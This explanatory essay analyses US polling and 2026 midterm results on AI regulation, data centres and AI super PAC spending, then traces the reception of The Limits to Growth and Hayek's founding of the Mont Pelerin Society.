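Trump's "hoax" posts may have widened the partisan gap in concern about AI. Politico's pollster questioned people on 13–15 September, just as the posts appeared. Among both Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Including those who saw a significant risk, the totals were 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters, a gap of nine points. Four weeks later, the gap in the ABC poll was 16 points. But the questions were worded differently, and Politico's poll grouped people by past vote while ABC's grouped them by party, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the president's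 posts influenced Republicans.

The parties agree much more about what government should do. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% said AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), while 8% said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

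It is easy to say that human control is important, but people did not rate everything on the list that highly. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about half gave the same weight to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, which was Trump's main reason for developing AI quickly.

### Few voters put AI first

Before the midterms, Pew Research Center asked voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). AI ranked 11th, just behind gun policy, with 44% calling it very important. The economy ranked first, at 84%. AI was very important to 54% of voters backing Democratic candidates and 34% of those backing Republicans.

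Voters can call nearly every issue important when a poll asks about each one separately. When The Argument's poll made people choose their top two, only 6% named AI. Jain notes that 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction was likely and named AI. The other 4% who named AI must have had different reasons, such as jobs.

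People may tell a pollster that humanity will probably die out yet care more about petrol prices. Some may give the dramatic answer without much thought. Others may believe it but see nothing they could do about it with their vote, particularly when neither candidate in their district has mentioned AI.

The best evidence of change over time comes from the Democratic pollster David Shor, whose firm, Blue Rose Research, repeatedly ranks the same number of issues. In January 2026 it ranked AI 29th out of 39, although no issue had gained more importance over the previous year (Blue Rose Research 2026). After Coxon's resignation, Shor put AI 22nd, roughly level with crime, and said its salience had increased as much in one week as in the whole year before (quoted by thezvi). The January survey used online panels, so its levels should be treated with some caution, but the direction is plausible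 and fits the sudden interest in Congress.

A Quinnipiac poll, covered in WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), gives a quite different impression. Nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI. But the question describes the candidate only by that one position, while real voters also know the candidate's party and have views on inflation and immigration. The result is good evidence that supporting guardrails won't lose a candidate many votes, but not that it will win an election.

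### What explains the trend?

Four explanations are common: the thermostat, the year's incidents, data centres, and jobs. The polls let us test each of them to some extent.

Under Wlezien's thermostatic model, demand for AI rules should have risen after January 2025, because Trump had removed some of the existing ones. Pew's question about concern can't test this because it isn't about what government should do. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asks whether government has done too little or too much to regulate AI. In February and March 2026, 65% said too little and 8% said too much, according to its *AI Topline* (2026). Subtracting the second figure from the first, as Wlezien did for defence spending, gives net support for more regulation of 57 points overall, 68 among Democrats and 46 among Republicans.

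The thermostat model predicts strong demand for regulation in both parties when government supplies very little of it, so it is a reasonable explanation for the high demand in these polls. But the polls cannot show that demand rose. Annenberg's figures begin a year after the repeal, and people may have wanted far more regulation under Biden as well. In October two-thirds of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, still told ABC pollsters that the federal government was not doing enough. The White House accord, then about two weeks old, had not visibly reduced the demand.

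The incidents of 2026 came too late to explain most of the concern. More than half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's June survey, before the Hugging Face attack. In Reuters/Ipsos polls spanning the September warnings, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% on 20 September, The Straits Times's *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and a three-point difference between two polls of that size could easily be chance. That poll came after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, and 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown.

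The news seems to have done much more to make AI feel urgent to people who already disliked it than to change what people believed. In the same Reuters poll, 55% thought slowing down AI would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, and 73% prioritized safe development over staying ahead of other countries.

Opinion changed fastest on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which the public was evenly split, with 44% in favour. By the summer of 2026, 61% of Americans opposed a data centre near their home, up 12 points in four months, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). In the ABC poll in October, 72% of respondents overall and 58% of Republicans opposed a local data centre.

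Anger at data centres does not appear to be driving concern about AI in general. In the four months when opposition to local data centres jumped, Annenberg found that the share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed at 39%. Demand for regulation did not change either.

People also oppose data centres mostly because of the effects of the buildings themselves. Two-thirds of Americans in an August survey opposed having one in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that when respondents were asked to explain why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of life nearby and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry. Many more people worry about electricity prices when a pollster brings them up. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll,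 77% were worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares in both parties (Reuters, 2026). América TeVé's *Encuesta* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year, mostly among Democrats.

Worry about jobs explains more of the change in Pew's series, at least among young adults. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among people under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that under-30s are the only age group whose general concern about AI has kept rising. For Americans over 30, most of the rise had happened by 2023. The link between job worries and general concern is plausible because people starting their careers have the most to lose if companies stop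 hiring beginners.

The jobs explanation is less convincing when the parties are compared. The share of Democrats who expected fewer jobs rose from 58% to 75% in two years, as their general concern about AI also rose. Among Republicans the share barely moved, from 70% to 68%, while their concern fell. That drop in concern looks more like loyalty to a president who favours AI than a new view of its effects.

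The arrival of ChatGPT and the warnings that followed are therefore the most likely cause of the jump in 2023, and party cues are consistent with most of the change since then. Young people are an exception, and jobs are the best explanation for the change among them. Data centres mattered because they gave voters something local to vote against.

### What the super PACs bought

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy in the midterms. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light national rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is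 another large donor. Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and wants stricter rules.

Public First, which reporters often call the Anthropic super PAC, received $1 million from Amodei, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the group, on condition that none of the money went to elections, so the label is only partly right.

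Both networks claimed success, using figures in a syndicated report that NDTV Profit published after the election.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |
| Win rate | 59% | 85% |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when the report appeared. Estimates of the spending also vary. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, found $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the two networks' combined total. The difference probably comes partly from spending on races outside Congress, such as the election for governor of Florida.

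An 85% win rate doesn't prove that opposing AI regulation is popular, because a group can get a high win rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Suppose a super PAC backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95% chance of winning, and eight in close races. It can expect 38 wins from the safe seats, so even if it loses every close race, its win rate will be about 79%. A rival that backs only close races and wins six out of ten will have a lower win rate, although it may have changed several results. To measure the effect of the spending, we would need to know how each candidate would have done without it.

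Leading the Future's spending looks a lot like the first group's. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge analysed both networks' records up to late October and found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, mostly in races with an uncertain outcome.

The tactic comes from the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls it "back the winners" and notes that a group linked to the crypto company Coinbase endorsed 39 candidates in 2024, 32 of them incumbents. White counts $74.7 million of crypto and AI money on the losing side of competitive races in 2026, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in one Senate race in Ohio, and AI groups lost far less.

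Spending on a candidate in a safe seat may give a donor access to a member of Congress for the next ten years, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat among its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

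The networks' biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores was the candidate most identified with AI rules, and he lost even though Public First outspent the industry by nearly two to one. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. That makes the result weak evidence of voters' views on the issue, and it makes it harder for Leading the Future to warn other politicians that regulating AI would end their careers.

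The victory hurt Leading the Future in other ways. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the group's only named Democratic funder said he would not give again, and Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In the general election, Leading the Future made its biggest bet in a competitive race on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. It spent $4.1 million or $4.8 million, depending on the count. She lost the heavily Republican state to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname referred to data centers and the industry behind them, which is a different concern from losing control of AI.

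Public First could point to the House victories of Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major state AI laws in Colorado and California. Wiener had also written SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Rutinel's victory is the more useful evidence, since he unseated a Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, in a competitive district. Public First had spent $600,000 against Evans. It also spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, in his primary, but he then lost the general election in a district redrawn to favour his party.

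### Did voters endorse AI safety?

Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Some evidence supports his view. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry. Jon Ossoff, a senator from Georgia whom some expect to run for president, won easily and used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning of human extinction.

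Democrats won nearly everywhere, including Senate races in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina, and many issues other than AI helped them. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump. Its exit polls found that most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration measures had gone too far, and attacking Iran had been a mistake. For the second election running, most said inflation was a hardship. Just over half had an unfavourable view of the Democratic Party, so many of its voters were not endorsing its platform, let alone any one part of it.

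Party seems to have mattered much more to voters than AI policy. Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, found that most Republicans backed by either Public First or Leading the Future lost. If voters had been choosing candidates for their views on AI, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done much better than those backed by Leading the Future. There were only a few such races, so this is limited evidence.

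Data centres are more likely to have changed votes. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in the NBC exit poll 23% of voters called them "crucial" to their choice for Congress, another 33% called them a "major" factor, and 76% opposed one in their own community. As with the Quinnipiac question, asking about a single issue makes it look more important than it would in a ranking. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that data centres were not the most crucial issue. Most Republicans also opposed a new one near them, but they mostly voted Republican anyway.

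In the August survey, opponents of data centres favoured the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. The link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. This is the most careful evidence that the issue helped Democrats, but it comes from one survey of 1,000 people and can't establish which opinion came first. Trump was loudly promoting data centres, which gave people who had already decided to vote against his party a new reason to dislike them.

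Ohio is the clearest case. Jon Husted, the Republican senator, had supported tax breaks for data centre developers, and his opponent, Sherrod Brown, attacked him for it. Months before the vote, the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee described the issue as an anchor around Husted's neck, and a party has no reason to invent such a weakness in its own candidate. Brown won despite $64 million in spending by the crypto industry.

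The Texas result is more ambiguous. Governor Greg Abbott had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced that it would issue no new permits for data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said the pause was in name only. Either voters didn't believe him or they wanted a Democrat for other reasons, and no poll shows which.

Ballot measures are easier to interpret because they had no candidate or party label. Voters approved limits on data centre construction in 40 of 41 cases, including an outright ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. A few of these measures went beyond data centres, such as one in Kansas against a type of battery storage. Even so, the results strongly suggest that voters were rejecting more construction.

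Dislike of AI seems to add to the opposition to local data centres, but that opposition may not amount to support for AI safety. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as higher energy prices. CBS also found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good are more likely to oppose a local data centre. In the August survey, though, only 13% of people mentioned distrust of AI or its makers when they could give any reason. A developer might satisfy many of the others by promising quiet machines, recycled water and lower bills, none of which would make an AI system easier to control.

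An AI safety group that claims the result as its own is forming the kind of alliance Leicht warned about, with people who have a different grievance. Limits on construction might slow AI down by restricting the supply of computing power, or they might push data centres into other states or countries. Voters who wanted lower electricity bills would be content with either outcome.

Belief in AI safety arguments was already widespread before the election, which probably did more to make them respectable than to persuade more of the public. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money. They may be overestimating how many people voted based on AI, but a politician who makes that mistake will still vote for regulation. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had already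 taken up the argument about extinction after reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, thezvi reports. His colleagues now have a practical reason to listen to him and others like him.

Neither party has yet won the public's trust on AI. In April, the two were about level in the ABC poll. By October, 26% of Americans trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 19% the Republicans, but 49% trusted neither. Approval of Trump's handling of AI was 30% overall, 80% among Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement, and 49% among other Republicans. A Republican senator who wanted AI rules would therefore have many voters on their side but the president's most loyal supporters against them.

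Such senators matter because, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. It would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so a network that wants Congress to do nothing has to win over far fewer people than one that wants a law.

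## The Limits to Growth since 1972

In March 1972 four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), a short book arguing that economic growth would probably end within a century. They had built a computer model of the world, and concluded that if population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use kept growing as before, the most probable result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industry. They also thought people could still choose a stable economy that met everyone's basic needs, and that starting early would improve the chances.

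The study was for the Club of Rome, an informal association of about seventy scientists, industrialists and other prominent people, none of whom held public office. Its leader, Aurelio Peccei, was an Italian manager with ties to Fiat and Olivetti. The Volkswagen Foundation paid for the research.

### How World3 works

The model, World3, simulates the years 1900 to 2100. It grew out of a prototype by Jay Forrester, an MIT professor who had pioneered computer simulation of systems with many interacting parts. World3 treats the world as a single unit, without countries. It has one population, one resource that stands for all minerals and fuels, and one kind of long-lived pollution, joined to industry and farming by about a hundred causal links.

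Growth comes from two positive feedback loops, in which an increase causes a further increase. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, part of which goes into building new factories. Deaths and worn-out machinery counteract this growth. Industry also uses up resources and releases pollution, while pollution and food shortages shorten lives. Some of these effects arrive decades late, so population and industry can grow past the level the planet can support before anything stops them.

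In the "standard run", people go on behaving as they did in the previous century. The world starts 1970 with enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use, but use keeps growing. As the best ores run out, mining takes more machinery and money. Turner (2008) explains in *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality* that mining takes 5% of industrial capital until about half the original resources are gone, and 60% by the time only a quarter is left. Too little investment is then left to replace worn-out factories. Industry collapses, and farms and hospitals lose the fertiliser, machines and energy they depend on. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls as more people die.

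Meadows and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse by adding better technology from 1975.

| Added to the standard run | What stops growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new materials by three quarters | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut by three quarters | Shortage of food |
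| The same, with farm yields also doubled | Pollution |

Combining all of these measures with birth control for everyone who wants it only delays the collapse until late in the 21st century. Growth ends in every run, but some "stabilized" runs avoid the collapse. These combine technology with two-child families, longer-lasting machinery and a preference for services over goods.

These runs are scenarios: they describe what follows from a set of assumptions, whereas a prediction also claims that the assumptions will hold. Meadows and colleagues compared their aim to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will fall, without knowing when or where it will land. They left the vertical scales off their graphs so that nobody would read exact figures from them. But they also wrote that, without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This is a confident conditional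 prediction, so readers had some reason to take the book for a forecast.

### Fame and early criticism

Turner says that the book sold millions of copies and appeared in 30 languages. *Reducing consumption key to a sustainable future* (2008), a press release from his employer, the Australian research agency CSIRO, claims more than 30 million copies. The book was well timed. Americans held the first Earth Day in 1970, and the United Nations held its first big conference on the environment in Stockholm three months after the book came out. The Arab oil embargo made shortages easy to imagine, but it began only in October 1973, so it can't explain the book's early success. Turner suggests that the quick recovery from the embargo may later have reduced public concern.

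Economists were hostile from the start. William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, published the best-known critique in 1973. He was criticizing Forrester's prototype, and objected that nobody had checked its relationships against data and that it had population growing faster as people became richer, when the evidence showed the opposite. The second objection applies less to World3, in which better health and education services lower the birth rate. His objection that Forrester had left too little room for new technology and substitutes applies to both models.

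A group at the University of Sussex criticised World3 itself in the same year, arguing that the collapse disappears if technology improves steadily. Suppose industrial output grows by 4% a year and engineers make a one-time cut in pollution per unit of output, to a quarter of its original level. After about 35 years, output has quadrupled and total pollution is back where it started. If engineers instead cut pollution per unit by 4% every year, total pollution never rises. Most of the technology in World3 improves only once, so growth was bound to cancel out the gains.

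The reasonable reply from Meadows and colleagues is that each further improvement tends to cost more. They cite a sugar plant where removing a pound of waste cost less than $1 at first but $60 once 95% of the waste was gone. Improving by a steady 4% a year might therefore become too expensive. But those are the costs of one technology at one time, and better equipment can lower them. The central question about growth is how long steady improvement can continue, and in World3 the answer is mostly an assumption.

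### From Carter to Reagan

Official interest continued despite the economists' criticism. President Carter ordered a study of the world's prospects in 1977, and the *Global 2000* report appeared in July 1980. It warned that, if present trends continued, the world in 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and ecologically less stable. The study used projections from government agencies instead of World3, but it raised the same concerns.

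Carter lost the election that November. Ronald Reagan's administration, which favoured growth and lighter regulation, dismissed the report. In his second inaugural address, in 1985, Reagan said there were no limits to growth when people were free to follow their dreams. Oil prices were falling by then, and oil and many other commodities stayed cheap for most of the next two decades.

The economist Julian Simon gave the argument for this optimism in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). He reasoned that when something becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, waste less and invent substitutes. He concluded that human ingenuity is the resource that matters most.

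In 1980 Simon had challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, known for his warnings about overpopulation, to choose any raw materials and bet on their prices. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more in September 1990 than in September 1980, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him. All five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 because the $1,000 worth of metals had lost more than half its real value.

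The result embarrassed people who expected shortages soon, but Ehrlich did not help write *The Limits to Growth*, and the bet did not test its model. The book predicted that most important minerals would be extremely costly in a hundred years, and the bet ran for only ten. In the book's separate simulation of chromium, one of Ehrlich's five metals, the price stays low for decades because mining technology improves. The price then rises, and people use less chromium and switch to other metals, as Simon said they would. The disagreement was over whether technology would stay ahead of depletion for a century.

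The decade of falling metal prices that won Simon the bet does weaken one argument in *The Limits to Growth*, which cited recent increases in the prices of mercury and lead as a sign that scarcity was already starting. But Ehrlich would probably have won the same bet from 2000 to 2010, because metal prices soared after 2000, largely due to demand from China.

### The prediction that the book did not make

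Many people dismiss *The Limits to Growth* because it supposedly predicted that the world would run out of resources, or collapse, by 2000. The claim seems to come largely from one table of minerals and fuels. For each resource, the table gives the number of years that known reserves would last at the current rate of use, s, and then at a rate of use that grows by a fraction r every year:

years = ln(rs + 1) / r

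For oil, s was 31 years and r was 0.039, which gives 20 years. The last column repeats the calculation with five times the known reserves, which gives 50 years for oil.

| Resource | Years at constant use | Years with growing use | Years with growing use and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Silver | 16 | 13 | 42 |
| Oil | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
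| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |

Anyone who reads only the third column and counts from 1970 will find ten of the book's 19 resources exhausted before 2000. If reserves are five times larger, only gold runs out by then. Known reserves include only what companies have found and can extract at a profit, and they usually grow, so they are a poor guide to what is in the ground. The World3 modelers assumed a much larger stock, and Turner notes that the world economy is still growing in 2000 in all of the model's scenarios.

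Turner traces the error to 1972, when three economists reviewed the book for the *New York Times*. They said the book claimed that silver, tungsten and mercury would be exhausted within 40 years, and they said that every run of the model ended in collapse. Bjørn Lomborg, a well-known critic of environmentalists, used the shorter resource lifetimes in 2001 and left out the longer ones. The mistake also got into school materials and economics textbooks. In 2002 even the United Nations Environment Programme, which had no wish to discredit environmental warnings, reported that the book had concluded the world would collapse by 2000.

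Turner collected these examples to defend the book, and they don't show how many of its critics relied on the error. The book also contributed to some of the confusion by stating that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the then-current growth rate, and warning only in the next paragraph that real availability depends on much more complicated factors. The objections from Nordhaus and the Sussex group don't depend on the false summary. But someone who has heard only that summary has no reason to look at the model, because the year 2000 has passed.

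### Checking the model against the data

Turner compared three scenarios with what happened between 1970 and 2000. He left out earlier years because the modellers had used them to set up World3. The figures below show the percentage by which each scenario was above or below the real value in 2000.

| Variable | Standard run | Technology only | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
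| Birth rate | +15 | +5 | −30 |
| Death rate | +40 | −10 | 0 |
| Services per person | −5 to +30 | +35 to +80 | +45 to +90 |
| Food per person | −5 | +100 | +25 |
| Industrial output per person | +5 | +35 | +10 |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to +30 | −10 to +20 |
| Long-lived pollution | +15 | −55 | −55 |

The standard run does best overall, which is impressive for a simple model after 30 years. But its perfect score on population comes from overestimating both births and deaths, two errors that cancel out. If there were really 22 births and 9 deaths a year per thousand people, the model's errors would turn these into about 25 births and 13 deaths, so the population would grow by about 12 per thousand instead of 13.

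A more serious problem is that, in 2000, resources were running down 80% to 415% faster in the standard run than in reality, and pollution was rising 80% faster. Turner himself treats a gap of more than 50% in a rate of change as a discrepancy. A shortage of resources causes the collapse in the standard run, and pollution causes it when resources are more plentiful, so the model did poorly on the two trends that matter most to its conclusion.

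Turner counted only energy as a resource and assumed that other minerals would not run short, which favoured the book's critics. He measured pollution by the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air since 1900. Meadows and colleagues regarded carbon dioxide as a pollutant, but their examples of the pollution in World3 were lead, mercury, asbestos, pesticides and radioactive material. A sceptic can fairly object that carbon dioxide does its damage in a different way, so a good match on quantity is weak evidence that the model has the effects right.

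Later comparisons found a similar fit but disagreed about where it leads. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) updated the data and again found that the standard run matched well. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) covers four scenarios and uses ten variables, according to the news article *Society is right on track for a global collapse*. The two scenarios that fitted best both show growth stopping within about a decade, but only one ends in collapse, which is caused by pollution. The standard run, in which resources run short, was no longer among the best fits. Herrington, a director at the consulting firm KPMG, was not a complete outsider, because she also advised the Club of Rome.

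In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2024, first published in 2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the settings of a 2005 version of World3 to match the data as closely as possible. The adjusted model still showed a collapse in the coming decade, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later than before. The settings that changed most were how long industrial equipment lasts, how long pollution takes to do harm, and how long it takes to develop land for cities and industry.

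This result bears on an old dispute over how sensitive the model is to its settings. Foresight Institute's *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism*, a scathing response to Turner's first study, claims that changing just three settings by 10% makes the collapse disappear. Turner, citing the modellers' own tests, says the collapse survives large changes to many settings. Both could be true if the three settings are carefully chosen. Nebel and colleagues' work suggests that the collapse isn't an accident of the original numbers. However, they were looking for the best fit to past data, not for ways to avoid collapse, and because they adjusted the model to fit that data, the fit isn't an independent test of the model.

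### Can the data decide yet?

So far the data can test World3's account of growth much better than its account of collapse. Herrington found that even the worst-fitting scenario differed from the data by amounts that were "rarely big and sometimes insignificant". All the scenarios begin in the same world of 1970, and they differ most after growth stops.

The parts of the model that cause the collapse had also hardly taken effect by 2000. Mining becomes very expensive in World3 once less than half the resources are left, but Turner estimates that between 76% and 91% of the world's energy resources remained. Pollution takes 10% off life expectancy when it reaches 40 times its 1970 level, but by Turner's measure it had not quite tripled. Without these two effects, the model would have matched the data up to 2000 almost as well.

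Turner answers that everything in World3 is connected, so a serious mistake in one part would have spread to the others and spoiled the fit. This is a good argument for links that were already active, such as those between investment and output, but it does little to support a link that had barely any effect yet. Turner accepts that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or good independent evidence about the thresholds.

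A better test will come in the 2030s. Turner's lower estimate of resources implies that extraction costs will rise noticeably from about 2030, and Nebel and colleagues' version of the model peaks soon. If food and industrial output per person are still rising in the late 2030s, that will be strong evidence against the collapse scenarios. A fall would be harder to interpret, because a war or a long depression could also cause one.

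### What caused the fall, and who has come back

Politics can't explain why economists rejected *The Limits to Growth*, because they criticized it in 1972 and 1973, when concern about the environment was high and Reagan was still governor of California. They had a professional interest in defending growth and the price system, but their main criticism, that the book's World3 model gives too little weight to technology, was sound.

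The American government lost interest because of the 1980 election. Officials had known about the economists' objections for seven years when Carter's administration published *Global 2000*, and no new finding against World3 explains why the next administration ignored such warnings. Cheap oil made the change easy to defend. Simon won his bet only in 1990, long after the government had changed its position. The model's faults therefore account for most of the damage to its standing among economists, while politics accounts for most of the damage in Washington. The false summary of the book probably did more to keep its reputation low than to lower it, since the summary was most persuasive once 2000 had arrived without a collapse.

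The recovery since 2008 has mostly been among researchers who study sustainability, whose journals now publish tests of World3 as ordinary scientific work. Journalists have also covered this research. On the book's fortieth anniversary, Smithsonian magazine's *Looking Back on the Limits of Growth* said that recent research supported the book's conclusions and that the world was "on track for disaster". Some of this coverage approves of the book but repeats its critics' mistake of treating a scenario as a prediction. Even the title of the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) calls the model's output a forecast.

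The book's reputation shows much less sign of recovery among economists or governments. Turner wrote in 2008 that nobody had taken up its recommendations for fundamental change, and no large country has since made an end to growth its policy. The book's methods have been accepted far more widely than its conclusions. World3 was the first model to link the world economy with the environment. Researchers now routinely use such models and compare scenarios, including climate researchers who expect growth to continue.

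## Hayek, Keynes and the changing mood in economic policy

Economists never liked *The Limits to Growth*, but their own theories also go in and out of favour. Since 1970 Western governments have turned away from the ideas of John Maynard Keynes, returned to them and turned away again. Keynes, a British economist who died in 1946, argued that an economy can stay in a slump for years because people and firms spend too little, and that the government should then borrow and spend to make up the shortfall. His best-known opponent was Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian who taught in London. Hayek blamed slumps on bad investments people make when credit is too cheap, and thought that extra spending only delayed the correction.

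Skidelsky (2010), in *The Crisis of Capitalism*, takes Keynes's repeated comebacks as a sign that no school of economics wins permanently. He connects the rise and fall of these schools with shifts in social and economic power.

### Famous with the public, marginal among economists

Hayek published *The Road to Serfdom* in Britain in March 1944. He argued that a government that plans the whole economy must force people to follow the plan, so even well-meant planning ends in the loss of political freedom. According to Caldwell's *Mont Pèlerin 1947* (2020), the book made him famous at once, to his surprise. An American edition followed in September, then a condensed version in *Reader's Digest* and a publicity tour of the United States.

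Meanwhile, Hayek's standing with economists was falling. Keynes's theory seemed to explain the Depression of the 1930s, and in the same year as Hayek's bestseller the British government published a white paper on how it could keep unemployment down. In May 1945 Henry Simons, a Chicago economist with views close to Hayek's, circulated a plan for an independent institute. Collier reports in *Chicago. Henry Simons’ Hayek project proposal, 1945* that Simons feared economists like himself were dying out.

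Hayek's distance from other economists was partly his own choice. In 1950, as *Morality versus Money* (Mitch, 2015) recounts, he gave up his London chair in economics to become a professor of social and moral science at the University of Chicago, where he joined the Committee on Social Thought, outside the economics department. His interests had moved too. According to the chronology in the Online Archive of California's *Register of the Friedrich A. von Hayek papers*, he published a treatise on capital in 1941, but ten years later he was writing about John Stuart Mill's marriage and then about psychology.

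### Who paid for the Mont Pelerin Society

In August 1945 Hayek asked the William Volker Fund, a foundation in Kansas City, for $500,000 to set up an international society of liberal scholars, meaning those who favoured free markets and limited government. McVicar, in *Aggressive Philanthropy*, describes how William Volker made millions from home furnishings and spent them on the city's poor and on reforming its government. His nephew, Harold Luhnow, later used the fund to promote ideas. Luhnow turned Hayek down within a month.

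The society began on a much smaller budget, and partly by luck. Albert Hunold, a spokesman for the Swiss watch industry, let Hayek hold a meeting with money he had raised for a journal that never appeared. Hayek then went back to Luhnow and asked only for the Americans' travel costs. Luhnow was interested until he saw the guest list. He wrote that some of his directors had had "a violent reaction" to it, and he wanted a committee to screen the guests.

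Hayek had already sent the invitations. He replied with eleven names and warned that the Swiss money might disappear if he postponed the meeting. Luhnow agreed to pay for all eleven, though one did not come, and asked Hayek to invite some others. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *William Volker Fund*, the fund paid for 17 Americans to travel in total.

Hayek and his guests met at Mont Pèlerin in Switzerland in April 1947. The guests did not all hold the same doctrine. Beforehand, the philosopher Karl Popper had wanted Hayek to invite some socialists. The economist Ludwig von Mises had objected even to Wilhelm Röpke, a German economist in Geneva whose support Hayek needed, calling him an "outright interventionist". The organisers preferred scholars and writers to businessmen, so that nobody would think business was behind the meeting. Hayek warned Luhnow not to expect immediate results.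 Eight members of the Mont Pèlerin Society eventually won the Nobel prize in economics.

Luhnow had hoped for something quicker. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, reports that he offered to finance an American version of *The Road to Serfdom*. He and Hayek settled on a study of competitive markets, which Aaron Director took on at Chicago's law school in 1946. Director's brother-in-law, Milton Friedman, joined the economics department that same term. Luhnow never got his book, but Caldwell thinks his efforts helped create the Chicago School, the group of free-market economists that formed around Friedman and his colleagues.

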